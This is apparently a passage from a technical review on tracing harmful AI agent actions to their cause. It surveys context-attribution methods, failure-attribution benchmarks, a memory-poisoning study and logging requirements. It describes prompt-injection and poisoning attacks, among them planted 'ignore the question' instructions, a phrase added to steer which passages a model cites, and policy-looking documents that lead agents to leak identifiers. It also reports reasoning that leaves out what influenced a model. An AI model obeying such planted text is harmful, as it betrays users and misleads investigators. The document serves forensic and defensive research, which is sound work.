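Other tests check whether a service runs the model it claims to. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that 187 academic papers had used 17 unofficial resellers of model access, and it found evidence of false model claims at some of the services it audited. *KBF* (2026), which compares answers to selected factual questions, caught all 155 model substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. *AgentProv* (2026) told apart all 630 pairs of models in its evaluation by looking at which tools each model chose. However, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) notes that someone can train a weaker model to pass such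 audits.

Timing is the larger problem when investigating an incident. These tests need many fresh responses, and *API-TAIL* treats a substitution as undetectable from any single response. An audit in March is therefore weak evidence of which model answered one request in February.

Cryptographic proofs could tie an output to specific model weights without the verifier needing to trust the provider. The obstacle has been computing time. Karvonen and colleagues cite an earlier system that took about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a random sample of the model's layers, which took 28 seconds on a laptop for the small model GPT-2. Changing a single output token afterwards made the proof fail. In *Sable* (2026), the verifier also recomputes the seed and checks the sampling, which would prevent a provider from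 swapping in a different random draw later. None of these proofs shows where the context came from, so a proof would still be valid if an operator had put a forged web page into the prompt before running the model.

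## Tracing an action to a passage in the agent's context

An investigator can use replays to test a suspected passage, but an agent's context may hold hundreds of passages, and the investigator may not know which to suspect. Context attribution methods score every passage by how much it contributed to an output, which gives the investigator a ranked list of passages to test.

### Matching the words

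The simplest evidence is text that appears word for word in both the action and the context. If an agent sent money to an unfamiliar account, the investigator can search the context for the account number. Rarer text is stronger evidence. A long number is very unlikely to match by coincidence, but a match on a common phrase like "thank you for your help" is not useful evidence. The earliest match also shows where the text first entered the recorded context.

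Text overlap between an agent's output and a passage in its context shows where the words came from, but the instruction to output them may be in a different passage. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, planted two sentences in a long document to test their tracing method. One stated that Bob's favourite phrase was "No idea". The other told the model to ignore the user's question and output Bob's favourite phrase. Searching the document for "No idea" finds the first sentence, which is harmless by itself, but misses the instruction in the second.

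### Removing one passage at a time

Leave-one-out scoring measures influence instead of matching words. The investigator feeds the output $y$ through the model twice, once with the full context $C$ and once without passage $c_i$, and calculates how far its log-probability falls:

$$s_i = \log P(y \mid C) - \log P(y \mid C \setminus c_i)$$

This is the same calculation as for comparing candidate prompts, with the shortened context as the second candidate. It avoids the repeated sampling that a replay needs, but it measures the probability of these exact words, not of harm in general. If an agent e-mails a client list to a stranger, most of the tokens in the e-mail are clients' names. The model would almost never produce those names without the file that contains them, so that file would probably score far higher than the page with the instruction to send the list. The investigator can reduce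 this problem by scoring only the part of the output in question, such as the recipient's address.

Redundant passages cause a different problem. In another example from Wang, Zou and colleagues, a user asks when the second season of the television series *Andor* comes out. One passage in the context is an instruction to output "April 22, 2025", and another gives that date as the answer. Removing only one of them changes little, so both score close to zero.

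Shapley values, which come from game theory, repair this by testing each passage together with every possible subset of the others:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{R \subseteq C \setminus \{c_i\}} \frac{|R|!\,(n-|R|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(R \cup \{c_i\}) - v(R)\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of passages and $v(R)$ is the probability of the output when the context contains only the passages in $R$. The result is the average amount by which adding the passage raises that probability when the investigator adds all the passages one at a time in random order.

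In an invented version of the *Andor* case, the answer has a probability of 0.01 with neither passage and 0.95 with either or both. Adding the planted instruction raises the probability by 0.94 in the half of the possible orders where it comes before the genuine report, and by nothing in the rest. Its Shapley value is the average of these, 0.47, and the genuine report's is the same.

The two values add up to the full effect of 0.94. Shapley values always do, but this is only a rule for dividing credit, and it can hide an important difference. If the output had needed both passages, as with the sentences about Bob, each would also have scored 0.47:

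| Case | Rise from adding the passage to an empty context | Fall from removing it from the full context | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either passage is enough | 0.94 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Both passages are necessary | 0 | 0.94 | 0.47 |

Readers need the leave-one-out figure in the third column to tell whether the harm would have occurred without a given passage. To find every passage that could have produced the harm, they also need the other scores.

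### Searching long contexts

Computing exact Shapley values for $n$ passages requires testing $2^n$ subsets, which is impossible for a context of 200 passages, so researchers sample random orders of the passages instead. Even so, Wang, Zou and colleagues needed more than an hour per output to test 20 random orders on stories of about 18,000 words.

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the usual baseline for newer methods. It removes random sets of passages, records the output's probability each time, and fits a linear model whose weights are the passages' scores. It uses 64 runs by default and needs access to the model's token probabilities.

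TracLLM saves time by searching in groups. It divides the context into a few groups of passages, scores each group, keeps the best and splits those in half, repeating until each remaining group is a single passage. It combines leave-one-out, Shapley values and a test that gives the model each passage alone by taking the highest of the three scores. When the model's probabilities are unavailable, it can instead compare the wording of the new outputs with that of the original.

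*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's attention weights, which set how much information each token takes from each earlier one. For each passage, it averages the weights from the output's tokens to the passage's five highest-scoring tokens. It leaves out the rest because attention tends to concentrate on a few tokens, such as full stops. Duplicate passages also split attention between them. If the model represents $m$ planted tokens identically, none of them can receive more than $1/m$ of the attention. AttnTrace therefore repeats the calculation on 30 random samples of the context, each containing 40% of the passages, so that duplicates appear together less often.

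Both teams used the same test. Each long document contained five copies of an instruction to give a wrong answer, and each method had to pick five 100-word passages. The ranges cover three sets of documents.

| Method | Picks that contained planted text | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 17–21% | 182–464 |
| Shapley values, 5 random orders | 68–79% | 418–1,043 |
| ContextCite, 500 runs | 72–90% | 362–648 |
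| Single-passage test | 94–98% | 4–5 |
| TracLLM | 94–98% | 359–645 |
| AttnTrace | 96–99% | 19–44 |

Leave-one-out did badly largely because the context held five copies of the instruction, so removing one left four in place. It would probably do better against an attacker who planted a single copy. The experiment's design also favoured the single-passage test, because each copy worked alone. When the attack needed both sentences about Bob, that test found only 14% of the planted passages, while TracLLM found 95%.

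In a version of the test with three planted instructions, removing the five passages TracLLM picked also cut the attack's success rate on one set of documents from 77% to 3%. An investigator can run the same check by replaying the agent without the top-ranked passages.

AttnTrace needs attention weights, which providers of closed models do not reveal, so Wang, Geng and colleagues used a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to trace other models' outputs. With it, they found 92% of the planted passages behind GPT-5's wrong answers and 88% of those behind Claude 3.5 Haiku's. But the planted text stated both the question and the wrong answer, so almost any model could connect it to the output. Text that influences an agent without giving an order, such as the forwarded discussion in the university lab case, would be a harder test.

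The AttnTrace paper also tests the method on a healthcare agent with a poisoned memory store. An attacker had added three records designed to trigger a harmful action. The agent retrieved 50 records for each request, and AttnTrace picked five of them. Across five versions of the attack, it found 94% to 100% of the poisoned records, and removing its picks cut the attack's success rate from 76–93% to 2–7%. The ranking is therefore good for finding suspect records, but because only three were poisoned, an investigator who treated all five picks as planted would always be wrong about at least two.

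Asking a model to cite the passages behind an output takes much less computation, but an attacker can influence which passages it cites. When Wang, Zou and colleagues planted false facts among retrieved documents, 88% of the passages GPT-4o cited on one dataset were planted. Adding "Do not cite this passage" to the planted text reduced that share to 50%.

### Finding text that acts as an instruction

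*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searches the incoming data for planted instructions and ignores the agent's output. Its detector is a language model told to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text probably contains an instruction that diverted it.

PromptLocate splits the data into segments and uses a binary search to find the first segment whose addition to the preceding ones makes the detector flag the text. It sets that segment aside and repeats the search until the detector no longer flags the rest. It then looks for material that accompanied the instruction by checking whether a suspected segment makes the text after it less probable. The method does not need access to the agent's model.

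In one test of PromptLocate, an attacker wanted an AI summary of product reviews to complain of poor quality. For each of 30 products, the researchers mixed seven genuine reviews with three that each contained part of a planted prompt. They tested two ways of writing the prompt. PromptLocate wrongly flagged 1% of genuine reviews and missed 2% of planted ones with the first, and 0% and 4% with the second. Running PromptLocate's detector on each review separately was far worse. It wrongly flagged 44% and 68% of genuine reviews and missed 32% and 64% of planted ones, because a fragment of an instruction may not look like an instruction.

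The attack worked on only 30% of products with the first kind of prompt and 57% with the second, but PromptLocate found nearly all the planted reviews, including those that failed to change the summary. A flag from PromptLocate is therefore good evidence that someone planted an instruction, but weaker evidence that the instruction caused the output.

The low error rates also depend on the setting. Jia and colleagues intend PromptLocate for data already identified as contaminated, and every product in their test had planted reviews. On long documents, Wang, Geng and colleagues found that about 1,093 of the 1,173 tokens PromptLocate flagged were clean. They suspect that its detector wasn't trained on long texts. PromptLocate competes with their own method, but the error is too large to ignore. PromptLocate also helps little against planted misinformation, such as a false complaint in a review,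 because the text contains no instruction to find.

### Different questions about the same action

Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, point out that different parts of one action can have different sources, so the correct source depends on which part an auditor asks about. In their example, an airline's agent cancels a reservation. The airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why the agent called the cancellation tool, but the reservation number came from the customer's earlier request. In the case of the mailed client list, a planted page might explain why the agent sent it, while a file explains the contents.

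Leave-one-out and ContextCite produce one ranking per output, regardless of the investigator's question. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, A3Bench, that includes the question in the input. Its 1,396 questions are about actions that agents took in simulated customer service and prompt injection tests. The questions cover the policy behind an action, the origin of a value, the effects of an earlier failure, and the source of unsafe behaviour. The correct answer is the point in the history at which the relevant rule, value, failure or instruction first took effect. A typical question has 23 earlier steps to search, 19 of them irrelevant.

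GPT-5.6 drafted the answers and people checked them. For 17.6% of the questions, at least one reviewer flagged that another source was also plausible. In one published example, a customer gives an e-mail address that is not on file, the agent's search fails, and the agent searches again with a second address. The benchmark's answer is that the first search is the source of the second, but the customer's mistaken message seems an equally good answer.

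Most of the questions concern agents running on GPT-4.1, a closed model, so Liu and colleagues use three open models with 2 to 3 billion parameters as stand-ins. Each one receives the history and a choice between the agent's actual action and an alternative based on the question. For a question about a number, the alternative is to act without committing to that number. The method then calculates how strongly a small change to each token would shift the stand-in's preference, and gives more weight to tokens related to the question:

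$$w_i = a_i\, e^{R_i/\tau}$$

Here $a_i$ is the token's effect on the preference, $R_i$ is its similarity to the question, and $\tau$ controls how much that similarity counts. A passage's score is the sum of its tokens' weights divided by the square root of the number of tokens, so that long passages do not rank highest just because of their length. If all three stand-ins rank the same passage first, the method selects that passage. Otherwise, a slightly larger model chooses from their top candidates.

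The rankings follow the question. In 40 histories, Liu and colleagues kept the action fixed and replaced the question with a different kind that had a different source. The score for finding the original source, which is 1 when it always ranks first and 0.5 when it always ranks second, fell from 0.67 to 0.36. The score for finding the new question's source was 0.70.

On 1,041 questions held back for testing, the system found the correct source 64.5% of the time. The best frontier model in the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6, managed 60.4% when given the whole history and the question. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (61.2–67.8% and 57.3–63.6%). Without the questions that reviewers had flagged, the lead shrinks to 70.4% against 67.9%, and Claude is slightly ahead if the four kinds of question count equally. The overall figures also conceal large differences between them:

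| Question | Small stand-ins | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did this value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Which earlier failure led to it? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What was behind the unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

The second and fourth questions matter most for an agent that may have followed planted text, and Claude did better on both. But the stand-ins run on the investigator's own machine, which may matter if the history is confidential.

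Most of the stand-ins' errors on the second question came from choosing a later copy of the value. In one case, a customer asks an agent to find a new address in past orders. The ZIP code 77242 first appears in an order record at step 12. The agent uses it to change another order at step 17, and then to update the customer's account. Asked where the code came from, the system chose step 17, the agent's own action, while Claude correctly chose step 12. A text search for "77242" would also have led to step 12. With planted text, the same error could shift suspicion from the text to the agent.

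It is also unclear how much these scores reveal about the model that acted. On a separate set of histories from an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, Liu and colleagues found that stand-ins that often chose different actions from Qwen could still find the labelled source better than Qwen itself. They take this as support for using stand-ins, which is fair if the aim is to find what a careful reader would call the source. But it also means that a method can score highly on A3Bench without capturing what caused the model's action. Liu and colleagues accept that the traces describe the visible history and do not establish causes inside the model or assign responsibility.

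### Innocent passages at the top of the list

Ranking the passages always puts one first, even when the true source is missing from the log or nothing in the context was at fault. Most of the tests avoid this problem because the researchers planted the text themselves and knew that the attack had worked. In a real case, an investigator may have a harmful output and not know whether there was an attack.

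Google's AI search summaries once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. The context included a joke comment from Reddit, and Wang, Zou and colleagues report that TracLLM can identify such a comment as the source. The model would probably not have given the advice without the comment, but the comment's author was joking with other people, and the model presented the joke as a tip. A comment planted to sabotage the summaries could have received the same score from TracLLM, so the investigator still has to find out who wrote the passage and why it was there.

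Wang, Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the model also influences the output, but their method divides the credit only among passages. If the agent picks the wrong line from an ordinary contact list, the list may therefore rank first even though nothing is wrong with it.

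## Telling a model fault from planted text

To tell whether planted text or the model was at fault, investigators usually check the session log, the step-by-step record of what the agent read, wrote and did. Many logs are too long for a person to read, so researchers have tested whether language models can find the fault instead, a task called automated failure attribution.

### Finding the step that went wrong

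The usual starting point is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs by teams of cooperating agents. It defines the origin of a failure as the earliest step at which a correct action would have led to success. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, use the same definition, which amounts to

$$t^* = \min\{t : Z(\tilde\tau_t) = 1\}$$

where $\tilde\tau_t$ is the run as it would have continued after a correction at step $t$, and $Z$ is 1 if that run succeeds. A judge, usually a language model, has to name this step and the agent that took it. The benchmark came with three protocols: the judge reads the whole log at once, reads it one step at a time, or narrows down the location by binary search. According to Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), who later tried all three on planted text, the benchmark's accuracy on ordinary failures was 53.5%. That figure is for naming the right agent.

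Newer models do better, but they still name the right agent more often than the right step. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested Anthropic's Opus 5 on Who&When's two sets of logs. It named the right agent in 66.7% of the automatically generated logs, which average 9 steps, and in 82.1% of the hand-crafted ones, which average 29. It named the right step in 50.8% and 35.7%, respectively. An agent can act many times in one run, so a judge can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 logs, in which case a single hand-crafted log would change the score by 3.6 percentage points.

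In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set of 12,326 failed runs. For each one, they replayed the opening of a successful run exactly and then injected one error, so they knew where the failure began. Jin and colleagues compared several methods on the text-only part of this benchmark and on two older ones. The table gives the percentage of logs in which each method picked the right step.

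| Benchmark | Random guess | GPT-5.6 Luna, whole log | GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | ReCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically generated | 16 | 27 | 32 | 45 |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | 6 | 18 | 19 | 33 |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 13 | 15 | 29 | 36 |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 6 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| Who&When Pro, text only | 26 | 33 | 64 | 91 |

ReCast feeds the log to an open model and trains a small network to recognise faulty steps from that model's internal activity. It scored 91% on the only benchmark in the table that Jin and colleagues also trained it on. It may have learned to recognise injected errors, which would not help with a real incident. Its scores of 27% to 45% on other benchmarks better indicate how it would do on unfamiliar logs.

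There may also be no single correct step to blame for a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that failures often have several plausible attributions, and that language models had seemed so bad at attributing them largely because of limitations in the benchmarks.

A more serious limitation for an investigator who suspects planted text is that these benchmarks are about agents' mistakes. Liu, Xi and colleagues sort errors into 17 types, such as hallucination, goal drift and poor delegation, but none covers an agent that followed a stranger's instruction. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats attacks as a separate problem and leaves them to "poisoning forensics". An investigator would therefore have to know whether there had been an attack before choosing a tool, and that is often what is in dispute.

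### Reading a log and running a test

Although the definition of $t^*$ is counterfactual, most judges never run the corrected version. In Xia and colleagues' method, a judge estimates from the log which correction would have saved the run. Other models then reread the log along with the judge's answer, and vote. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that a judge who labels a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. They cite an earlier study in which failures to verify work were common in successful runs too.

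In one collection of attacks on agents, replies from outside services carried the planted text in 84.9% of the successful attacks. This doesn't show that such replies are especially dangerous, because 84.6% of the labelled test tasks had put the text there to begin with. An investigator who used the 84.9% figure as a base rate would be repeating a choice made by the test's designers.

Long logs cause another problem, because judges tend to settle on a plausible explanation before they have seen all the evidence. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, collected 50 failed runs with a median length of 286,000 tokens. The fault could lie with the model, the scaffolding, the environment or the grader. Opus 4.8 had an F1 score of 0.471 after its first reading. Asking it to reconsider raised the score only to 0.479, but asking it to look for evidence it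 had not yet examined raised it to 0.608. GPT-5.5 improved equally with either request. On the short Who&When logs, where the judge had already seen nearly everything, asking GPT-5.5 to keep searching lowered its accuracy from 51.6% to 43.7%.

Some of the 50 runs had failed because of the test itself, for example because a service broke down or the grader did not match the instructions. On its first reading, Opus 4.8 attributed only 5% of these failures to the test. One more round of searching raised the share to 50%, and the model did not wrongly blame the test for any other failure.

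Other judges err in the opposite direction. *Verifying the Verifiers* had people and models decide whether a coding agent or a defective task caused each failure. The people agreed closely with one another ($\kappa$ = 0.929, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the best model, which could run the code, came fairly close ($\kappa$ = 0.833). Weaker models blamed the task too often and gave plausible defences of the agent. Before relying on an automated judge, an investigator should therefore test it on similar cases with known answers to see which way it errs.

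### The Misattribution Gap

Ahad and colleagues tested the case that the benchmarks leave out. They set up three agents that retrieved policies, summarised them and wrote a report for executives. The agents shared a memory store with 90 ordinary documents. The researchers added one that looked like company policy and led the agents to include a prohibited customer or patient identifier in the report.

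They tried 70 such documents, one at a time, and counted 65 as valid attacks. On average, these raised the violation rate by 69 percentage points with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and by 51 to 64 points with four other models. By the counterfactual definition of cause, the documents caused a large share of the violations.

The researchers then applied the three Who&When protocols to 64 cases to see whether they would attribute the harm to the model or the memory. The binary search attributed it to the model in all 64. Reading the whole log at once gave 32 answers for the model and 32 for the memory, no better than chance. The step-by-step protocol returned "memory_ambiguous" every time. Only the binary search results fit Ahad and colleagues' summary that the attribution system confidently attributed all 64 failures to the model.

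They call the result the Misattribution Gap. If a company trusted the binary search's finding, it would retrain its model and leave the document in the store, where the agents would retrieve it again. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that, for agents with lasting memory, stopping one harmful event doesn't show that anyone has repaired its cause.

The study calculates a probability of $5 \times 10^{-22}$ for the 64 straight errors, assuming a method that is right 53.5% of the time. But the 53.5% is the accuracy for picking the right agent out of several, which is a different task from choosing between model and memory. The calculation also assumes that the 64 cases are independent, but one description of the set suggests that it combines cases from three experiments, one of which used only eight planted documents in 25 scenarios.

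All 64 cases involved planted text, so the test cannot show how the methods behave when a model is at fault. If the binary search returns "model" whatever the cause, its verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1 and an investigator should ignore it. Calculating the ratio would require a matching set of logs from a faulty model with a clean memory store.

### What the impossibility proof assumes

Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that no audit of the model can tell the two situations apart. It compares a sound model that has a planted document in its store with a faulty model that has a clean store. The researchers take any log from the first system, replace the planted document with neutral filler, and adjust the faulty model to commit violations at the same rate. They conclude that the two systems produce identically distributed logs $L$, so that

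$$\frac{\Pr[L \mid \text{planted document}]}{\Pr[L \mid \text{faulty model}]} = 1$$

This is right for an auditor who sees only the reports and the safety filters' verdicts, since a faulty model could produce the same reports. But the logs in the proof also record which documents each agent retrieved. Anyone who opens those documents can see that the agents in one system retrieved a policy that called for the identifier, while the agents in the other retrieved filler.

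Another flaw in the swap is that neutral filler might never come up in the agents' searches. The store finds documents by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The proof assumes that filler whose embedding has the same length would appear in the same search results, but similarity also depends on the embedding's direction.

Testing the models separately would also distinguish the two systems. With no planted text in the store, the faulty model would still commit violations and the sound one would mostly stop. Under the theorem, red-teaming (deliberately probing a model for bad behaviour) is one of the methods that cannot work, but that holds only if the testers leave the planted document in place or never compare results with and without it.

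The theorem is therefore best read as identifying two records an investigator needs, the contents of the memory store at the time and the history of who added each document. The contents can be enough to find the cause, but only the history can show whether an attacker planted the document or the company's own compliance staff uploaded a badly drafted policy. The text and its effect on the agents could be identical in both cases, but in the second the operator would be the source. The store in the experiment kept no source labels, so an investigator could not have used it to distinguish the two cases.

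### Removing documents one at a time

The researchers' counterfactual test shows that attribution is possible with access to the store. It first runs the agents three times to check that the violation recurs in at least two runs. It then removes one document, beginning with those the agents retrieve most often, and runs the agents three more times. If the violation is absent from most of these runs, the test identifies that document as the cause. Otherwise, it puts the document back and tries the next.

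Ahad and colleagues tried this on 25 attacks and 14 harmless scenarios. In one attack the violation did not recur, so there was nothing to test. The method found the planted document in 21 of the other 24, or 87.5%, and raised no false alarms. A tool that judged documents by their content found none. All three misses involved gpt-oss-20b and health records. The model kept including identifiers after the researchers removed the document, which they attribute to clinical vocabulary that had built up in the store. The agents' outputs went back into the store after each session, so earlier reports may have preserved the planted rule.

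These figures come from the last of six runs. Between runs, the researchers changed the procedure and replaced one document. Two earlier runs each had one false alarm. There were few scenarios, so the 95% Wilson intervals are wide, at 69% to 96% for the detection rate and 0% to 22% for the false alarm rate.

Three repeats are also too few for a real investigation. Suppose the agents commit a violation in 80% of runs. If the investigator removes an innocent document, there is still about a 10% chance that at most one of three runs shows a violation, which would make the document look responsible. If the investigator tests five innocent documents before reaching the planted one, the chance of wrongly naming one of them is 42%. When a removal seems to work, the investigator should repeat it many more times and put the document back to check that the violation returns.

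The harmless scenarios may have been an easy test, because the method stops at its first step if no violation recurs. A better test would use a model that commits the violation without planted text. Ahad and colleagues had five such cases among their 70 planted documents, but excluded them because gpt-oss-20b included the prohibited identifier just as often without the documents. That was reasonable in a study of attacks, but an investigator can't do the same. Someone who found one of those five documents in a company's store would probably blame it for violations that would have happened anyway.

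### What the agent's reasoning reveals

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. In 59 of the 65 valid cases, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning cited the planted document as its authority for including the identifier. A person who read that reasoning would have known which document to check, even though the binary search pointed to the model.

In the remaining six cases, the agent included the identifier without citing the document. All six documents had weaker effects than average in the study, raising the violation rate by 33 or 50 points. The agent's reasoning may therefore be least informative when a document is only one of several influences.

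Earlier experiments found that models mentioned what had influenced them much less often. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always "A". The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons and did not mention the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. The best current models are much more capable than all of these, so their rates may be different.

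The kind of influence probably matters as much as the model's age. A model that follows a company policy can cite it as a respectable reason for what it does, but nobody would cite a pattern in the answers as a reason. If this is right, a model's reasoning is more likely to reveal planted text that looks like a legitimate rule than text that works by suggestion or changes the agent's tone.

This affects how much an investigator can conclude when the reasoning doesn't mention a document. In the planted-policy experiment, the reasoning left out an influential document 9% of the time. If it never cites a document that had no influence, an omission is about 11 times as likely when the document had no influence as when it did. At the rate Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out hints, the ratio is 1.3, so an omission is almost no evidence that the document had no influence.

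A citation is not conclusive either. The agent cited 59 of the 65 influential documents, but an investigator needs to know how often it also cites documents that made no difference. The five excluded documents would be a good test. If the agent cited them in its reasoning too, a citation shows that it read the document and found it relevant, but not that the document changed what it did.

Models' internal states can also contain information that their answers leave out. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal states of small open models as the models read logs of failed runs. With Qwen 7B, the classifier identified the faulty step in 47.6% of the automatically generated logs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3%. Some of the gap may be due to the classifiers' training on labelled examples, which the models didn't have. Still, a model's failure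 to name a fault is weak evidence that the model has no information about the fault.

Asking an agent about an incident afterwards is less reliable than reading what it wrote at the time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment from *The Self-Correction Illusion* in which researchers took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and presented it, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claim rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. An agent reviewing its own log may therefore miss an error it would have caught in someone else's. Its context may also have changed since the incident, as the MJ Rathbun agent's probably had by the time it commented on its guidance.

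Investigators often cannot read the model's reasoning. Raj and colleagues point out that many proprietary models do not expose it, so the decisive mistake may not be visible in the log until several steps after it occurs.

An agent's reasoning is most useful as a lead when the agent wrote it before acting and it names something specific, such as a document or a message. The investigator can then read the item, check that the agent retrieved it, and re-run the agent without it. Reasoning is unreliable evidence of the agent's motives, and influences it doesn't mention may still have affected the agent. Citing a policy also doesn't show that the policy is genuine, because the agent usually has no more information than the log contains about who put the document there.

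## What agent logs record and what the standards require

Replaying a session, or removing documents from it one at a time, requires records that someone kept before anything went wrong. Common monitoring software can keep most of these records, but it usually saves the text the agent read only if the operator turns that on. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require logs from some agents, but it doesn't list the text they read among the things to record.

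### The records an investigator needs

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The full context of each model call, with the source of each part | Which text could have influenced the output, and what to put into a replay |
| Operator and user messages, with the account that sent each | Whether a person asked for the act |
| Dated versions of the system prompt and configuration files, with the author of each change | Which standing instructions applied, and who wrote them |
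| Memory reads and writes | When a remembered sentence entered the store, and from where |
| Tool calls and their complete results | What the agent did, and what third-party text it received |
| Model version and sampling settings | Which model to re-run, and how |
| Timestamps and identifiers that link the steps | Whether the agent read a text before or after it acted |

The full context is the most important record, but its role labels don't reliably show who wrote each part. The software therefore has to record the source of each part as it assembles the context, such as the file and its version, the sender's account, or the web address and time of retrieval.

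Memory makes tracing harder. Suppose an agent reads a planted page in March, saves a sentence from it as a note, and acts on the note in May. The context in May contains the note but not the page. To connect the note to the page, the software must store the page's address with the note in March and copy it into the log in May. If the agent paraphrased the page, the software can only list everything that was in the context when the agent wrote the note, which may leave several possible sources.

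Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, asks for a similar record of where each input came from, when it was retrieved, which agent read it and whether it influenced a decision. Logging software can't supply the last item, because measuring influence requires re-running the agent.

For configuration files, the investigator needs both the stored file and the text that reached the model, since scaffolding may truncate a long file, as OpenClaw did with TOOLS.md. A dated history of edits is also useful. MJ Rathbun's operator could not say when two lines of SOUL.md had appeared. An edit history would have shown the date and, if the operator and the agent had edited the file from separate accounts, which of them made the change.

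Complete records also let investigators draw conclusions from what is missing. If a log captures a random 95% of an operator's messages, it would miss an order to do harm 5% of the time. Finding no order is then 20 times as likely if the operator never gave one as if they did. If the log captures only half of the messages, it is only twice as likely. Both figures hold only if the operator did not deliberately give the order somewhere else, such as by editing a file outside the logged system.

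### What OpenTelemetry captures by default

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for the data used to monitor software. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one timed operation, and a linked series of spans forms a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specifies how to record calls to a language model as spans. The specification still has "Development" status, so details can change. TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure software, advises engineers not to treat the field names as final.

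The conventions cover much of the list above. They have fields for the model the program requested, the model the service reports using, and settings such as temperature and the random seed. A conversation identifier links messages from the same session. The conventions also cover retrieval, tool calls and agents' steps.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* makes the event that holds the chat history opt-in, although that history is the most important text for tracing harmful output. In an example from the database company Greptime (2026), one line of code starts monitoring OpenAI's Python library, but the developer must separately enable the capture of prompts and responses. An operator who added only that line would have logs without the prompts or responses.

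An older version, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, allowed software to capture prompts and responses only if the capture could be turned off. Caution is needed mainly because prompts can contain personal data, and very long contexts take up space and can slow the application.

In the case of the mailed client list, a log with the default settings might show that the agent fetched a web page at 14:02, called the model with 11,400 tokens of input at 14:03, and then used its e-mail tool. This is good evidence that the agent sent the e-mail. But if the agent had an ordinary reason to open the page, the same entries would appear whether the operator ordered the mailing, the model made a mistake, or the page contained a planted instruction. The log's likelihood ratio between any two of these explanations is therefore close to 1.

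If content capture is on, an investigator can read the text of a page the agent read and check whether it contained an instruction. OpenTelemetry defines the input field as the chat history given to the model. Its example includes a weather request and a call to a weather tool, with an ID that lets an investigator match the tool's result to the call.

These spans also describe the call from the side of the client, the program that contacts the model, so they can miss text that the provider adds after the request arrives. Some software also uses different names for the same information. In December 2025, forum user zxzinn (2025) pointed out in *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support* that Vercel's AI toolkit stored prompts under "ai.prompt.messages" instead of the standard "gen_ai.input.messages". An investigator who searched only for the standard name would have found no prompts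 and might have concluded that nobody had kept them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI used for tasks such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. That category would normally cover an agent that screens job applications, but almost certainly not MJ Rathbun, which submitted code and wrote blog posts. Many of the agents in the best-known cases are general assistants or coding tools, so the duties would not have helped much in investigating them.

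Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who checked the result.

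No such list exists for an agent that screens job applications. Its maker could plausibly argue that a log of decisions and tool calls is enough, even if it leaves out the applicants' documents. If one of those documents contained hidden text telling the agent to recommend that applicant, the log would show a strange recommendation but not the text that caused it.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market, which may not be the company that made the model. The deployer is usually the party investigators would call the operator.

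Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report once it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It doesn't first have to determine whether the prompt, the model or planted text caused the system's behaviour.

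The same article protects some of the evidence. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect later findings about the cause. Standard Intelligence, a compliance guide, interprets this as requiring providers to save the evidence before any rollback or configuration change, unless the system is still causing harm. That is sensible practice, but the article restricts investigations and does not clearly forbid every repair. The difference could matter in a case like Grok's in July 2025, when xAI had removed a line from the prompt by the next day.

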